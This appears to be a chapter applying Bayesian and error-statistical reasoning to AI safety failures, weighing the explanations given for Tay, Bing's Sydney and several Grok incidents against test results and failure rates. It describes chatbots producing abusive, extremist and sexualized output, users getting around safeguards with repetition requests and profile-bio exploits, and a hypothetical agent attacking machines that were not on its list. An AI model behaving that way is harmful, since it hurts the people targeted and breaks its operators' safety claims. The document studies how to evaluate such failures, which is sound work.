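The answer follows from the definition of conditional probability. Before the failure, the probability that S is true and A is false is P(S) × (1 − P(A | S)). The probability that S and A are not both true is 1 − P(A | S) × P(S). Dividing one by the other gives the new probability of S:

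> new P(S) = P(S) × (1 − P(A | S)) / (1 − P(A | S) × P(S))

In odds form, this is the standard formula without the fraction in brackets, so the new odds of S equal the old odds times the probability that the test was flawed.

Strevens separates this effect because a failed prediction usually contains more information than "something here is wrong". In the Moon example, his formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.13. Dorling's figure of 0.897 for the theory is higher because it also takes into account that the rivals could not explain the observation. Refuting the theory together with its assumption does the theory some harm, but the rest of the evidence makes up for most of it, so the harm is hard to see from the final figure alone.

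The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens relied on a much stronger idealization than it appeared. His formula gives the right posterior only if the rest of the evidence has no bearing on S. In the notation above, the fraction in brackets must equal 1, so that the failure is exactly as probable under a flawed test as under a false claim. This is seldom true. Strevens replied that he meant the formula to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from the refutation, not to approximate the total effect, and that the other parts still have to go into the final answer.

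Both points are right. The formula gives a reasonable starting figure while nobody knows which assumption might be false or what would happen if it were. Once somebody proposes a specific fault, a judge can estimate the fraction and should include it. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two Bayesian models and favors Dorling's.

### A reported failure of the coding assistant

Suppose a tester sends the coding assistant 100 requests and reports that one reply contained a working break-in program. Before the report, the judge gave the safety claim a probability of 0.9. The tester has been fairly careful, so the judge also gives each of the five assumptions a probability of 0.9. The judge treats them as independent, meaning that if one is false, the probabilities of the others don't change.

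The probability that all five assumptions hold is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so there was a 41 percent chance that the test was flawed somewhere. By Strevens's formula, the odds of S fall from 9 to 9 × 0.41, or about 3.7, and its probability falls to 0.79, so the universal claim is still likely to be true despite an apparent counterexample. The failure shows that at least one of the six statements is false, and because all six started at 0.9, each assumption also falls to 0.79.

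Now suppose the tester had checked each assumption well enough for the judge to give it a probability of 0.99. The chance of a flaw is then only 4.9 percent. The odds of S fall to 0.44 and its probability to 0.31, while the probability of each assumption falls only to 0.93. The transcript may be identical in both cases, but it is stronger evidence against S when the assumptions have been checked.

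Checking only some of the assumptions achieves much less, as the middle column of this table shows. That column gives the probability of S after the failure when the tester has raised the probability of some assumptions from 0.9 to 0.99 and left the rest at 0.9. The right-hand column adds an estimate of how well a flawed test explains the failure.

| Assumptions raised to 0.99 | S, from the refutation alone | S, if a flawed test would rarely produce this failure |
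|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Three | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Four | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| All five | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The last check has the largest effect on the middle column, because as long as one assumption remains doubtful, a defender can blame the failure entirely on it. A tester who authenticates the transcript perfectly has done most of the work, but gains little without finding out which version of the model replied.

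Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent, but a careless tester is likely to get several things wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, the probability that all the assumptions are true is higher than their product. If the five assumptions at 0.9 were always all true or all false, the chance of a flaw would be 10 percent, and the probability of S would fall to 0.47. If at most one of them could be false, the chance of a flaw would be 50 percent, and the probability of S would fall only to 0.82.

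### Excuses that explain the failure and excuses that don't

The right-hand column uses two estimates. If S is false, the tester's 100 requests would produce at least one break-in program with probability 0.8, which is about right for a model that writes one in response to 1.6 percent of such requests. If S is true and some assumption is false, a report of such a program has probability 0.05, because most flaws in a test wouldn't make a safe assistant appear to write a working program.

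The fraction in brackets is then 0.05/0.8, or one sixteenth. With every assumption at 0.9, the odds of S fall from 9 to about 0.23, so the probability of S falls to 0.19 instead of 0.79. The chance that the test was flawed was the same 41 percent, but a flawed test poorly explains what the tester saw.

The excuse that the tester used an older version of the assistant by mistake works only if there is reason to think that version writes break-in programs. If it was as well behaved as the version in the claim, it would have refused too, and the mix-up would not explain the reported failure. A forged transcript would explain the report perfectly, but if the judge thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that this tester would forge one, and no other flaw was possible, the probability of S would still fall from 0.9 to about 0.01. An excuse needs both to be reasonably probable beforehand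 and to make the failure likely.

Replays like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5 are one way to estimate these likelihoods instead of guessing them.

A failure can even count as evidence for the safety claim if the excuse for it is good enough. Dorling credits the biologist Hal Caswell with pointing out that Dorling's analysis allowed this. In the Einstein–de Haas experiment, physicists tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result differed from the prediction by a factor of 2 and nobody could explain why, but an effect of roughly that kind would have been astonishing without such currents. Physicists accepted the failed prediction as support for the theory, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

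A similar case could arise with an agent when the safety claim, S, is that it attacks only the machines on its list. During a test it attacks a stranger's machine, and the tester records a failure. It then turns out that a typing error had put the stranger's address on the list, and that the agent attacked no other outside machine. Suppose such an error had a 10 percent chance of occurring, and that an obedient agent would then behave exactly this way with probability 0.9. Suppose also that an agent that ignores its list would have produced the same result with probability 0.02. The odds of S are multiplied by 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02, or 4.5, which raises the probability of S from 0.9 to 0.98. If the agent had also attacked machines at three other companies, the typing error would not have helped S.

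### Mayo's objection that the numbers decide the answer

All these results depend on what the judge believed before the failure. If the judge in the first calculation had started with S at 0.5 and kept everything else the same, S would have ended at 0.29 instead of 0.79. Mayo thinks this defeats the whole approach, because a Bayesian can take any case in which scientists blamed an assumption and find priors that justify blaming it. She compares finding these priors to a homework problem. "Dorling's homework problem can be done in reverse", she writes, because someone who swaps the two hypotheses throughout the calculation will blame Newton and spare the assumption.

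The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to an example of their own. They took its success at matching scientists' actual reasoning as a sign that the Bayesian model is essentially correct. Mayo replies that redescribing a decision in Bayesian terms does not show that the decision was right. She also does not accept a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory, which leaves only 0.1 for every other theory, including those nobody has thought of.

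When Dorling reversed the priors, the assumption still took most of the blame, so the priors alone don't determine how the blame is divided. But Mayo's reversal also swaps the likelihoods, and Dorling's figure of 2 percent for the rivals was, like the priors, an estimate of what scientists believed. Her objection therefore still holds in a broader form, that the numbers put into the formula need a justification the formula can't provide.

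Mayo proposes investigating each assumption separately with what she calls a severe test, one that the assumption would very probably fail if it were false. She distinguishes having positive grounds for blaming an assumption from merely lacking adequate grounds to rule out an error in it, a distinction that Dorling's calculation does not make. In the Moon example, she argues, the evidence at best supported the weaker verdict, whereas a posterior of 0.003 suggests the stronger one. Her method allows a judge to conclude that nobody yet knows where the error lies.

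Her example is the 1919 solar eclipse, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed Einstein was right, blamed a distorted mirror. Supporters and opponents of Einstein argued about this at length, but according to Mayo nobody treated the strength of Eddington's belief as an argument. If anything, it made his opponents more suspicious. A detailed analysis of the data counted because it showed that the mirror was at fault.

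Under Mayo's approach, someone judging an AI failure would set aside all opinions about the developer's model while checking, say, whether the logging software works. This is good discipline, especially when the people checking the test work for the company that made the claim or for a rival. It also guards against a common abuse of the Bayesian method, in which a developer uses confidence in its own product as a reason to suspect every test the product fails.

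But Mayo's method helps less when someone must act before the investigation is complete. A company deciding tonight whether to switch off an agent can't wait for five severe tests, and a verdict of "undetermined" doesn't help it decide. The probabilities are rough, but they show whether the remaining doubt about the test is large enough to affect the decision.

The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Suppose an auditor approves a sound record 99 percent of the time and mistakenly approves a faulty one 5 percent of the time. Mayo wants error rates like these, which can be measured on records whose status is known. A judge who gave an assumption a probability of 0.9 should raise it to about 0.994 after it passes this audit. A tester can therefore move from the top row of the table to the bottom one without relying on anyone's enthusiasm.

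### Sober's comparison of four combinations

Elliott Sober agrees with Mayo that subjective priors are unsatisfactory, since one person's degree of belief gives nobody else a reason to assign the blame in the same way. But he keeps the likelihoods, and in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) he compares how probable the evidence is under each combination of hypothesis and assumption.

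In his example, a man named Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows whether the test kit came from a company in Madison or one in Middleton. The companies have measured how often their kits give positive results.

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Whichever kit it was, the positive result is far more probable if Newman is ill, by a factor of about 500 for Madison and about 200 for Middleton. The result is almost no evidence about which kit it was, because it slightly favors Madison if he is ill and Middleton if he isn't. So a result can be strong evidence about a hypothesis and almost none about the assumption tested with it, and we can show this without a prior probability for either. Sober takes this to refute the view that evidence must affect both alike.

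The coding assistant's failure gives the following table, using the same estimates as before.

| | All five assumptions hold | Some assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| S is true | 0 | 0.05 |
| S is false | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The bottom row is higher in both columns, so the failure favors "S is false" by a factor of at least 16, whatever the judge thinks of the assumptions. A developer and a critic who accept these four numbers must agree on this, even if they disagree about everything else.

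They might not agree on the 0.8. Sober warns that the likelihood of a vague hypothesis often has no objective value, because it is an average over specific versions of the hypothesis, weighted by how probable each version is. "S is false" is vague because it covers both an assistant that writes break-in programs half the time and one that does so once in 10,000 requests. In the second case, the tester's 100 requests would catch a genuine failure only about 1 percent of the time, and a report is more likely to come from a flaw in the test. With priors of 0.9 throughout, the probability of S would then fall only to 0.86, or to 0.64 if each assumption had reached 0.99. The judge should therefore compare S with specific alternatives, such as a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and report the result for each.

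Sometimes the likelihoods can't divide the blame at all. Suppose a second model scores the assistant's replies and marks nearly all of them as harmful. The assistant may be complying with nearly every request, or it may be refusing nearly every request while a programming mistake swaps the scorer's labels. Both explanations predict the scores equally well. Sober compares such cases to Descartes's evil demon, who makes one thing look exactly like another. He says holism is right about them, but that they are the exception in science. Here, a judge could find out which explanation is true by reading a few of the replies.

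Newman's case also illustrates, with numbers, Sober's point that one odd pregnancy test result is a poor reason to doubt the kit. The Madison company measured its kit's error rates on 2,000 people whose condition it already knew. If Newman's positive result turned out to be a false alarm, the estimated rate of false alarms would rise only from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,001. His result would have changed the estimate more if the company had tested the kit on only 20 people. Similarly, if a developer has checked transcript-scoring software against 2,000 transcripts that people had already labeled, one disputed verdict is strong evidence about the assistant but very weak evidence about the software.

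### Two people who disagree about the same failure

The developer of the coding assistant gives its safety claim, S, a probability of 0.99 and each of the tester's assumptions 0.9. The tester gives S 0.5 and, after weeks of work on the test, gives each assumption 0.99. Both accept the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.05. After the failure, the developer's probability for S is 0.72 and the tester's is 0.003. Both calculations are correct, and going over the transcript again won't bring the two closer.

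S and A can't both be true now, so anyone who still gives S a probability of 0.72 must give at least 0.72 to some assumption being false. The developer's probability that some assumption is false has risen from 0.41 to 0.83. The developer should therefore be able to say which assumption it doubts, and the most useful next step is for someone both sides trust to check that assumption.

Suppose they send the whole test to an auditor who approves 99 percent of sound tests and 5 percent of flawed ones.

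| | Developer's probability for S | Tester's probability for S |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After the failure | 0.72 | 0.003 |
| After one auditor approves the test | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| After a second, independent auditor approves it | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

Two audits are enough to make the developer give up a claim it was almost certain of at first. It can do this without adopting the tester's opinion of the assistant or of its own honesty.

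If the first auditor finds a flaw, the two remain far apart, with the developer's probability for S at 0.86 and the tester's at 0.05. A flaw that would rarely produce a break-in program is a poor explanation for one, and the tester has good reason to think that the assistant would have failed anyway. They need to repair the test and run it again with 100 new requests. On the estimate of 0.8, an assistant that violates the claim would pass a sound test only one time in five, so each clean run multiplies the odds of S by five. After five clean runs the tester's probability is 0.99 and the developer's is higher still, though these runs would do little to rule out an assistant that fails only once in 10,000 requests. If a sound rerun produces another break-in program, both should conclude that S is false.

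## Judging the developer's explanation

The developer and the tester could settle their dispute by sending the test to an auditor both trusted. After most public failures nobody appoints one, and the company that made the safety claim also diagnoses the fault. Its explanation amounts to a choice of which assumption to give up in place of the claim. Five well-known explanations from Microsoft and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, differ in the assumption they blame:

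| Failure | What the company or its owner blamed | Assumption in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, March 2016 | An attack by users | A3, the input was in scope |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Very long conversations and provocation | A3 |
| xAI's chatbot Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorized change to the prompt | A2, the system was the one claimed about |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions that a code update brought back | A2 |
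| Grok's images, from December 2025 | Users' requests and "adversarial hacking" | A3 |

A company that blames A3 says that the product worked as described, but someone used it in a way the claim never covered. If it blames A2, it admits that something was wrong with the product but says the fault was outside the model.

### Four tests for an explanation

Any failure can be explained somehow, so the judge needs a way to tell a diagnosis from an excuse. Four questions do most of the work:

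1. Is there evidence for the cause apart from the failure itself?
2. Does the explanation predict when the failure will stop, and where else it will appear?
3. Can people outside the company check it?
4. Does it leave the safety claim saying less than before?

An explanation that fails on both of the first two questions is an ad hoc rescue, the kind of repair that Lakatos called degenerating.

The prediction is most useful when the company removes the suspected cause and changes nothing else. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, comes close, but it shows only that something in the update was responsible.

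An explanation that outsiders can't check may still be true, but whoever judges it has to decide how far to trust a company with an interest in the answer.

The fourth question applies even to true explanations. "Our chatbot is polite, except to people who provoke it" covers fewer conversations than "our chatbot is polite", and the excluded conversations may be the ones people worried about. A judge can measure the loss by listing the situations that only the old claim covered and asking how many users will still encounter them.

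### Tay and the coordinated attack

Microsoft launched Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published two days after the launch, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It also admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack.

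Some independent evidence supported Microsoft's explanation. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reported that users had got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written. Those tweets were the users' words, so they don't refute a claim about what Tay says of its own accord. Other offensive tweets were "organic", meaning that Tay had composed them itself. An attack could have produced these too, though more slowly, because Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from the people it talked to. To tell the two kinds apart, someone would have to check what users had sent just before each tweet. Microsoft deleted most or all of the tweets, which was reasonable given their content, but outsiders could then no longer check.

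Outsiders couldn't check the vulnerability either, because Microsoft didn't describe it. In the first days it had a good reason, since it was still working on the problem and a description might have helped the next attacker. That reason weakens once the product is offline. The word "coordinated" also needs evidence. It suggests an attack beyond what an ordinary product should have to withstand, but one person acting alone can ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence.

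Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. It never relaunched Tay for long, so its explanation was never tested by putting a repaired version in front of the same users.

Very little of the original claim was left. Microsoft had stress-tested Tay to make talking to it a positive experience, and could point to XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had 40 million users. If the claim excludes people who try to make the chatbot misbehave, it excludes a group that anyone launching a bot on Twitter should have expected. Microsoft added that it could not fully predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes". This is true, but it would be equally true after any other failure, so it doesn't help explain this one.

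The Next Web (2016) praised Microsoft's statement for accepting responsibility when the company could have blamed the users. Madhumita Murgia of *The Telegraph*, quoted in Wikipedia, had suggested that Microsoft would call Tay a well-meaning experiment gone wrong and start a debate about how hateful Twitter users are. The statement partly supports both views, since Microsoft blamed users for the attack and itself for being unprepared. By admitting that it was unprepared, Microsoft conceded that Tay, as launched, was not safe where the company had deployed it.

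### Bing's chatbot and the long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. The chatbot argued with some users and insulted them. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It said most people wouldn't see this because it took a lot of prompting.

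People can test this explanation, unlike the one for Tay. If long sessions cause the hostility, short sessions should be free of it. Microsoft soon acted on this explanation, and *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Anybody in the preview could then check whether the chatbot turned hostile within five turns.

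The limit also made it fair to narrow the safety claim. "Bing's chatbot keeps its tone for five turns" is a weaker claim than "Bing's chatbot keeps its tone", but that week it covered every conversation a user could have, because Microsoft had narrowed the product along with the claim. This made the chatbot less convenient for users instead of exposing them to risk. If Microsoft had narrowed only the claim and left long conversations open, the claim would not have covered the people having them.

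The limit didn't separate Microsoft's two reasons, though, because five turns leave little time for either confusion or provocation. Long, friendly conversations would have been a fairer test of the first reason, and short, rude ones a fairer test of the second.

Microsoft then loosened the limit in stages. By the end of March 2023 it allowed 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Twenty is more than the 15 questions that Microsoft had first described as risky. If length were the whole cause and nothing else had changed, the hostility should have returned in the later turns. If it didn't, some other change had fixed it, and the judge would want to know which.

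An older complaint weakens part of the explanation. On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't independently confirm the replies but noted that they resembled the ones users were reporting in 2023. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, judged that the thread showed all the same misbehavior (Willison, 2023). The forum has since gone offline, so outsiders now depend on an archived copy.

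So the failure of February 2023 was probably a recurrence. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* attributed the trouble to "a handful of cases" and said that the company wouldn't typically find such long sessions in internal testing. This may be literally accurate, because the Indian complaint came from a user outside the company. But it doesn't follow that nobody could have known before the launch. If the 2022 conversation was long, it supports the diagnosis that long sessions caused the trouble, and shows that a warning had been on the company's own forum for almost three months. If it was short, length can't be the whole cause.

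Microsoft also argued that a company can't develop a product like this "solely in the lab", and many engineers would agree. But if testing before release can't find such failures, passing those tests is weak support for any claim that the failures won't happen.

### Grok and the unauthorized prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Two days later xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, in violation of company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

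The pattern of the failure is good evidence for a cause such as an edited prompt. Starting on one day, many users asked different questions and got replies about the same subject, and the problem ended within hours. Random token sampling would have given different users different oddities. An edited prompt would produce the same subject for many users, and the problem would end when somebody restored the old text.

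The evidence doesn't show that the change was unauthorized. xAI did not say who had made it, and Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company also didn't explain how an unauthorized person could get such access without anyone noticing at first. xAI could have explained this without naming the employee. Grok told users that its prompt had instructed it to accept the narrative as real. *The Batch*-style summaries treated this with suspicion, and *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that language models often make such things up.

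Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read what Grok is supposed to run on now, but they can't see the text that was running on 14 May, and they have to trust that the published version matches the live one. Around the same time, Grok's output also cast doubt on the established death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI hadn't clarified whether the prompt change was responsible. A company should specify which outputs its diagnosis covers, because otherwise it can extend the diagnosis to new failures or exclude them as convenient.

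xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources. An excuse of this kind gets more expensive with use. Suppose somebody believed that an unauthorized edit would happen about once in five years. The chance of two or more in the same three months would then be about 1 in 800. After the second incident, it is more reasonable to conclude that unauthorized edits at xAI were not rare, and a safety claim that assumed they were has lost that support.

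### Grok and the code upstream

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Within days Musk and xAI had given three explanations. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI then attributed the failure to an update in a "code path upstream" of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model" (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). On 12 July Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports both this post and the company's account.

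The three explanations can be combined. By xAI's account, the update brought back retired instructions that affected how Grok read users' posts and led it to mirror their tone, even when the posts were extremist. A chatbot doing that would look too compliant, and its training data would supply the extremist material. But in that case only the update was independent of the model, and the failure needed both the update and the model.

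xAI's version does make a sharp prediction. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and lasted 16 hours, so the extremist posts should begin after that hour and end by about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Posts on X carry the time, and anyone who had saved enough of them could check. The word "deprecated" suggests another check. If these instructions had been in use before xAI retired them, did Grok praise Hitler then? If it didn't, the instructions can't be the whole cause, and something newer must have made them dangerous. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

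The remedies don't help isolate the cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI removed the old code, "refactored the entire system" and published the new system prompt. The May remedies had not prevented this failure, although they dealt with much the same danger, unwanted instructions reaching Grok. They added a review of employees' edits to the prompt, but these instructions arrived with a software update.

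xAI called July an isolated incident, but a related failure followed within a week. Asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 searched the internet, found the viral jokes about the earlier posts, and answered "MechaHitler". Asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) records xAI's explanation and its remedy, another edit to the prompts, this time with the details on GitHub. Here outsiders could check a good deal. Willison had reproduced the searches for Musk's views and recorded one on video, and anyone could read the corrected instructions and repeat the question.

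### Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the altered pictures, some of which showed children. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The count includes harmless pictures, but the fourteenfold rise shows how quickly the practice spread.

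The earliest explanations came from Grok's own account, which mentioned "isolated cases" and, in an apology, "a failure in safeguards". Newspapers quoted both. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) found that Grok had written the apology because a user asked for one, while xAI stayed silent. Such text should carry no weight as a diagnosis, because the model has no special knowledge of what went wrong at the company.

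Musk answered in January that he knew of no case in which Grok had made naked images of minors. "Literally zero", he wrote. He said Grok produced images only when users asked and would refuse anything illegal. He added that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" could sometimes do something unexpected, in which case xAI would fix the bug at once. Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* quotes the post at length.

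Evidence about the requests counts against the hacking explanation. KEYT reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, analyzed 50,000 requests to Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that words such as "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were very common. These are plain requests. The flood didn't depend on tricks, though some people may well have used them.

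Musk's denial is also narrower than readers might think. He denied naked images of minors, whereas the first reports described minors in minimal clothing, so the denial and the reports could both be true. Anyone assessing the denial should write down exactly what it rules out before deciding whether anything contradicts it.

His statement that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal is a much broader, universal claim. Masnick and Bode, who write the blog Techdirt, report that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over such material. If xAI's case is that this person made illegal images with Grok, then Grok didn't refuse, and the lawsuit contradicts the claim, even if it is entirely fair to blame the user.

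The remedies didn't match the diagnosis either. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. This reduced the number of images, but subscribers can hack a prompt as easily as anyone else. Later that month X said that nobody would be able to get pictures of real people in revealing clothing from Grok's public account. In February nine reporters tested the new restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The public account no longer produced sexualized images in large numbers, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them, even after the reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or hadn't consented. xAI answered their questions with "Legacy Media Lies", which disputes the record itself (assumption A1) without identifying any error in it.

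A group of state attorneys general acknowledged that the measures seemed to have reduced the volume. In a letter quoted by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, they also wrote that the ability to create such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", because xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness. If they are right, there is no need to look for an outside cause, since the product was doing roughly what xAI had advertised.

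The courts may settle some of this. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued over images that they say continued to appear despite promised safety measures (Puri, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*). New Mexico sued on 1 December, alleging that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned xAI that Grok was prone to producing such material, "even unprompted" (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). No court has yet tested these allegations. If New Mexico can prove that Grok produced such images unprompted, Musk's explanation that it acts only on users' requests will fail for those cases.

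Grok's offensive posts came back too. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that X investigated racist posts in March 2026, and that in August users found they could make Grok post abuse by exploiting profile bios. The August posts plainly had an outside cause. But anyone with an account can write a bio, so a safety claim about a bot that reads bios has to cover what people write in them.

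### The developers' case and the critics' case

Companies are often right about outside causes. Users did feed Tay offensive lines, and Grok's failure did begin suddenly, which fits an outside cause. Anyone who treats every explanation as an excuse will blame models for faults in prompts and software, and engineers will retrain a model when they should have fixed the code.

People also make early statements with incomplete logs and under pressure from reporters. Microsoft explained Tay in two days. Musk gave his first account of the July failure one day after it, before xAI had finished investigating. Even a careful company may get the first version wrong, and Anthropic withdrew part of its diagnosis of the July 2026 break-ins about six weeks later. Revising a statement in public is a good sign. The judge should treat anything from the first week as provisional, note its date, and ask again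 a month later. If the company never follows up on an explanation, the judge should give it less credit over time.

Critics reply that a developer's explanation can be true and still count against a safety claim. If one unreviewed edit can make a chatbot promote a political story to people asking about something else, the product's safety depends on who can make that edit. If xAI's account of the May 2025 incident is completely accurate, it refutes any claim that the company's controls on the prompt were adequate.

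Developers can partly defend themselves, because chatbots follow their operators' system prompts and most would probably raise an odd topic if told to. So the May failure is much better evidence about the company than about the model's weights. The July failure is harder to defend this way. Matching the tone of other people's posts is an ordinary instruction, and one would hope that a model trained to decline extremist requests could follow it without praising Hitler. xAI could test this by giving the retired instructions and the same posts to Grok and several rival models, many times each. The instructions would deserve most of the blame if the rivals also praised Hitler, and Grok's training would if only Grok did.

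### A checkable explanation for the coding assistant

Suppose the coding assistant gives another user a break-in program on 19 June, and the developer publishes this:

> From 09:10 to 14:40 on 19 June, one of our 40 servers ran without the output classifier because an update had failed to install. At 14:40 we reinstalled the classifier and changed nothing else. An outside auditor has the installation records and the log of the reported conversation.

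The installation records are independent evidence because the server wrote them before anyone complained. The developer's explanation also predicts that the program came from the server missing the classifier. If the missing classifier had nothing to do with the failure and the servers share requests equally, the chance that the program came from that server is only 1 in 40. Finding that it did would therefore favor the explanation by a factor of about 40. If the log shows a different server, or a reply sent at 16:00, the explanation is wrong.

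Even if every detail of the diagnosis is correct, the claim still fails, because it was a promise to the website's users, and for five and a half hours some of them were getting an assistant without an output classifier. The diagnosis does preserve confidence in the other 39 servers. The developer can also use it to decide what to add to the next claim, such as a check that takes a server offline when its classifier fails to load.

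## Judging a claim that has been weakened to a failure rate

The developer of the coding assistant could add a check that takes a server offline when its classifier fails to load, then promise again that the assistant "does not give users" break-in programs. One more failure would refute that promise too. After two failures in a week, the developer may prefer to say that the assistant rarely writes such programs, which replaces a universal claim with a statistical one.

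The weaker claim is often more accurate, because the model's choice of words is partly random. Weakening a claim can also be a way to avoid refutation, since no single failure contradicts the claim that a model "rarely" fails.

### How much one failure counts against a rate

Suppose a developer claims that its model answers at most 1 request in 100,000 with a break-in program, and a tester who sends 10,000 requests gets one. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and the requests are independent, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or 9.5 percent. If ten testers each ran this test, about one would report a failure even though the claim was true. Two failures would be much harder to reconcile with the claim, because the chance of two or more is about 0.5 percent.

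The judge can also ask which failure rates are compatible with what the tester saw. The usual exact method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives a 95 percent confidence interval. For one failure in *n* trials, its lower limit is the rate at which one or more failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which one or none would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

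> Lower limit: 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), or about 0.025/*n*
>
> Upper limit: the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.025, or about 5.57/*n*

| Result | Lowest compatible rate | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 | 1 in 3,950 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 failure in 1,000 | 1 in 39,500 | 1 in 180 |
| 1 failure in 10,000 | 1 in 395,000 | 1 in 1,800 |

The highest failure rate compatible with a single observed failure is about 220 times the lowest, whatever the size of the test. One failure in 10,000 is therefore compatible with the developer's claim of 1 in 100,000, and also with a rate 55 times as high. So the test didn't refute the developer's claim, but it didn't support it either.

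A small rate can still mean many failures. If the product handles a billion conversations and the claim applies to each of them, a rate of 1 in 100,000 permits 10,000 failures. A critic who collects 500 genuine transcripts of failures hasn't refuted the claim, and the developer shouldn't call them a surprise. The developer could test the claim precisely from its own records, because even 10,500 failures in a billion independent conversations would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1 in 100,000.

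### Kaur's comparison of two rates

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, asks which of two failure rates a test result favors. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a widely used collection of harmful requests called AdvBench, and compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of 1 in 2,000. The binomial formula gives these probabilities:

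| Result in 520 prompts | If the rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the rate is 1 in 2,000 | Odds of the higher rate multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| One failure | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |

The figures in the last column match Kaur's. Neither a single failure nor a clean test should change anyone's mind much. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should put the probability of the higher rate at about 61 percent after a single failure and about 44 percent after a clean test.

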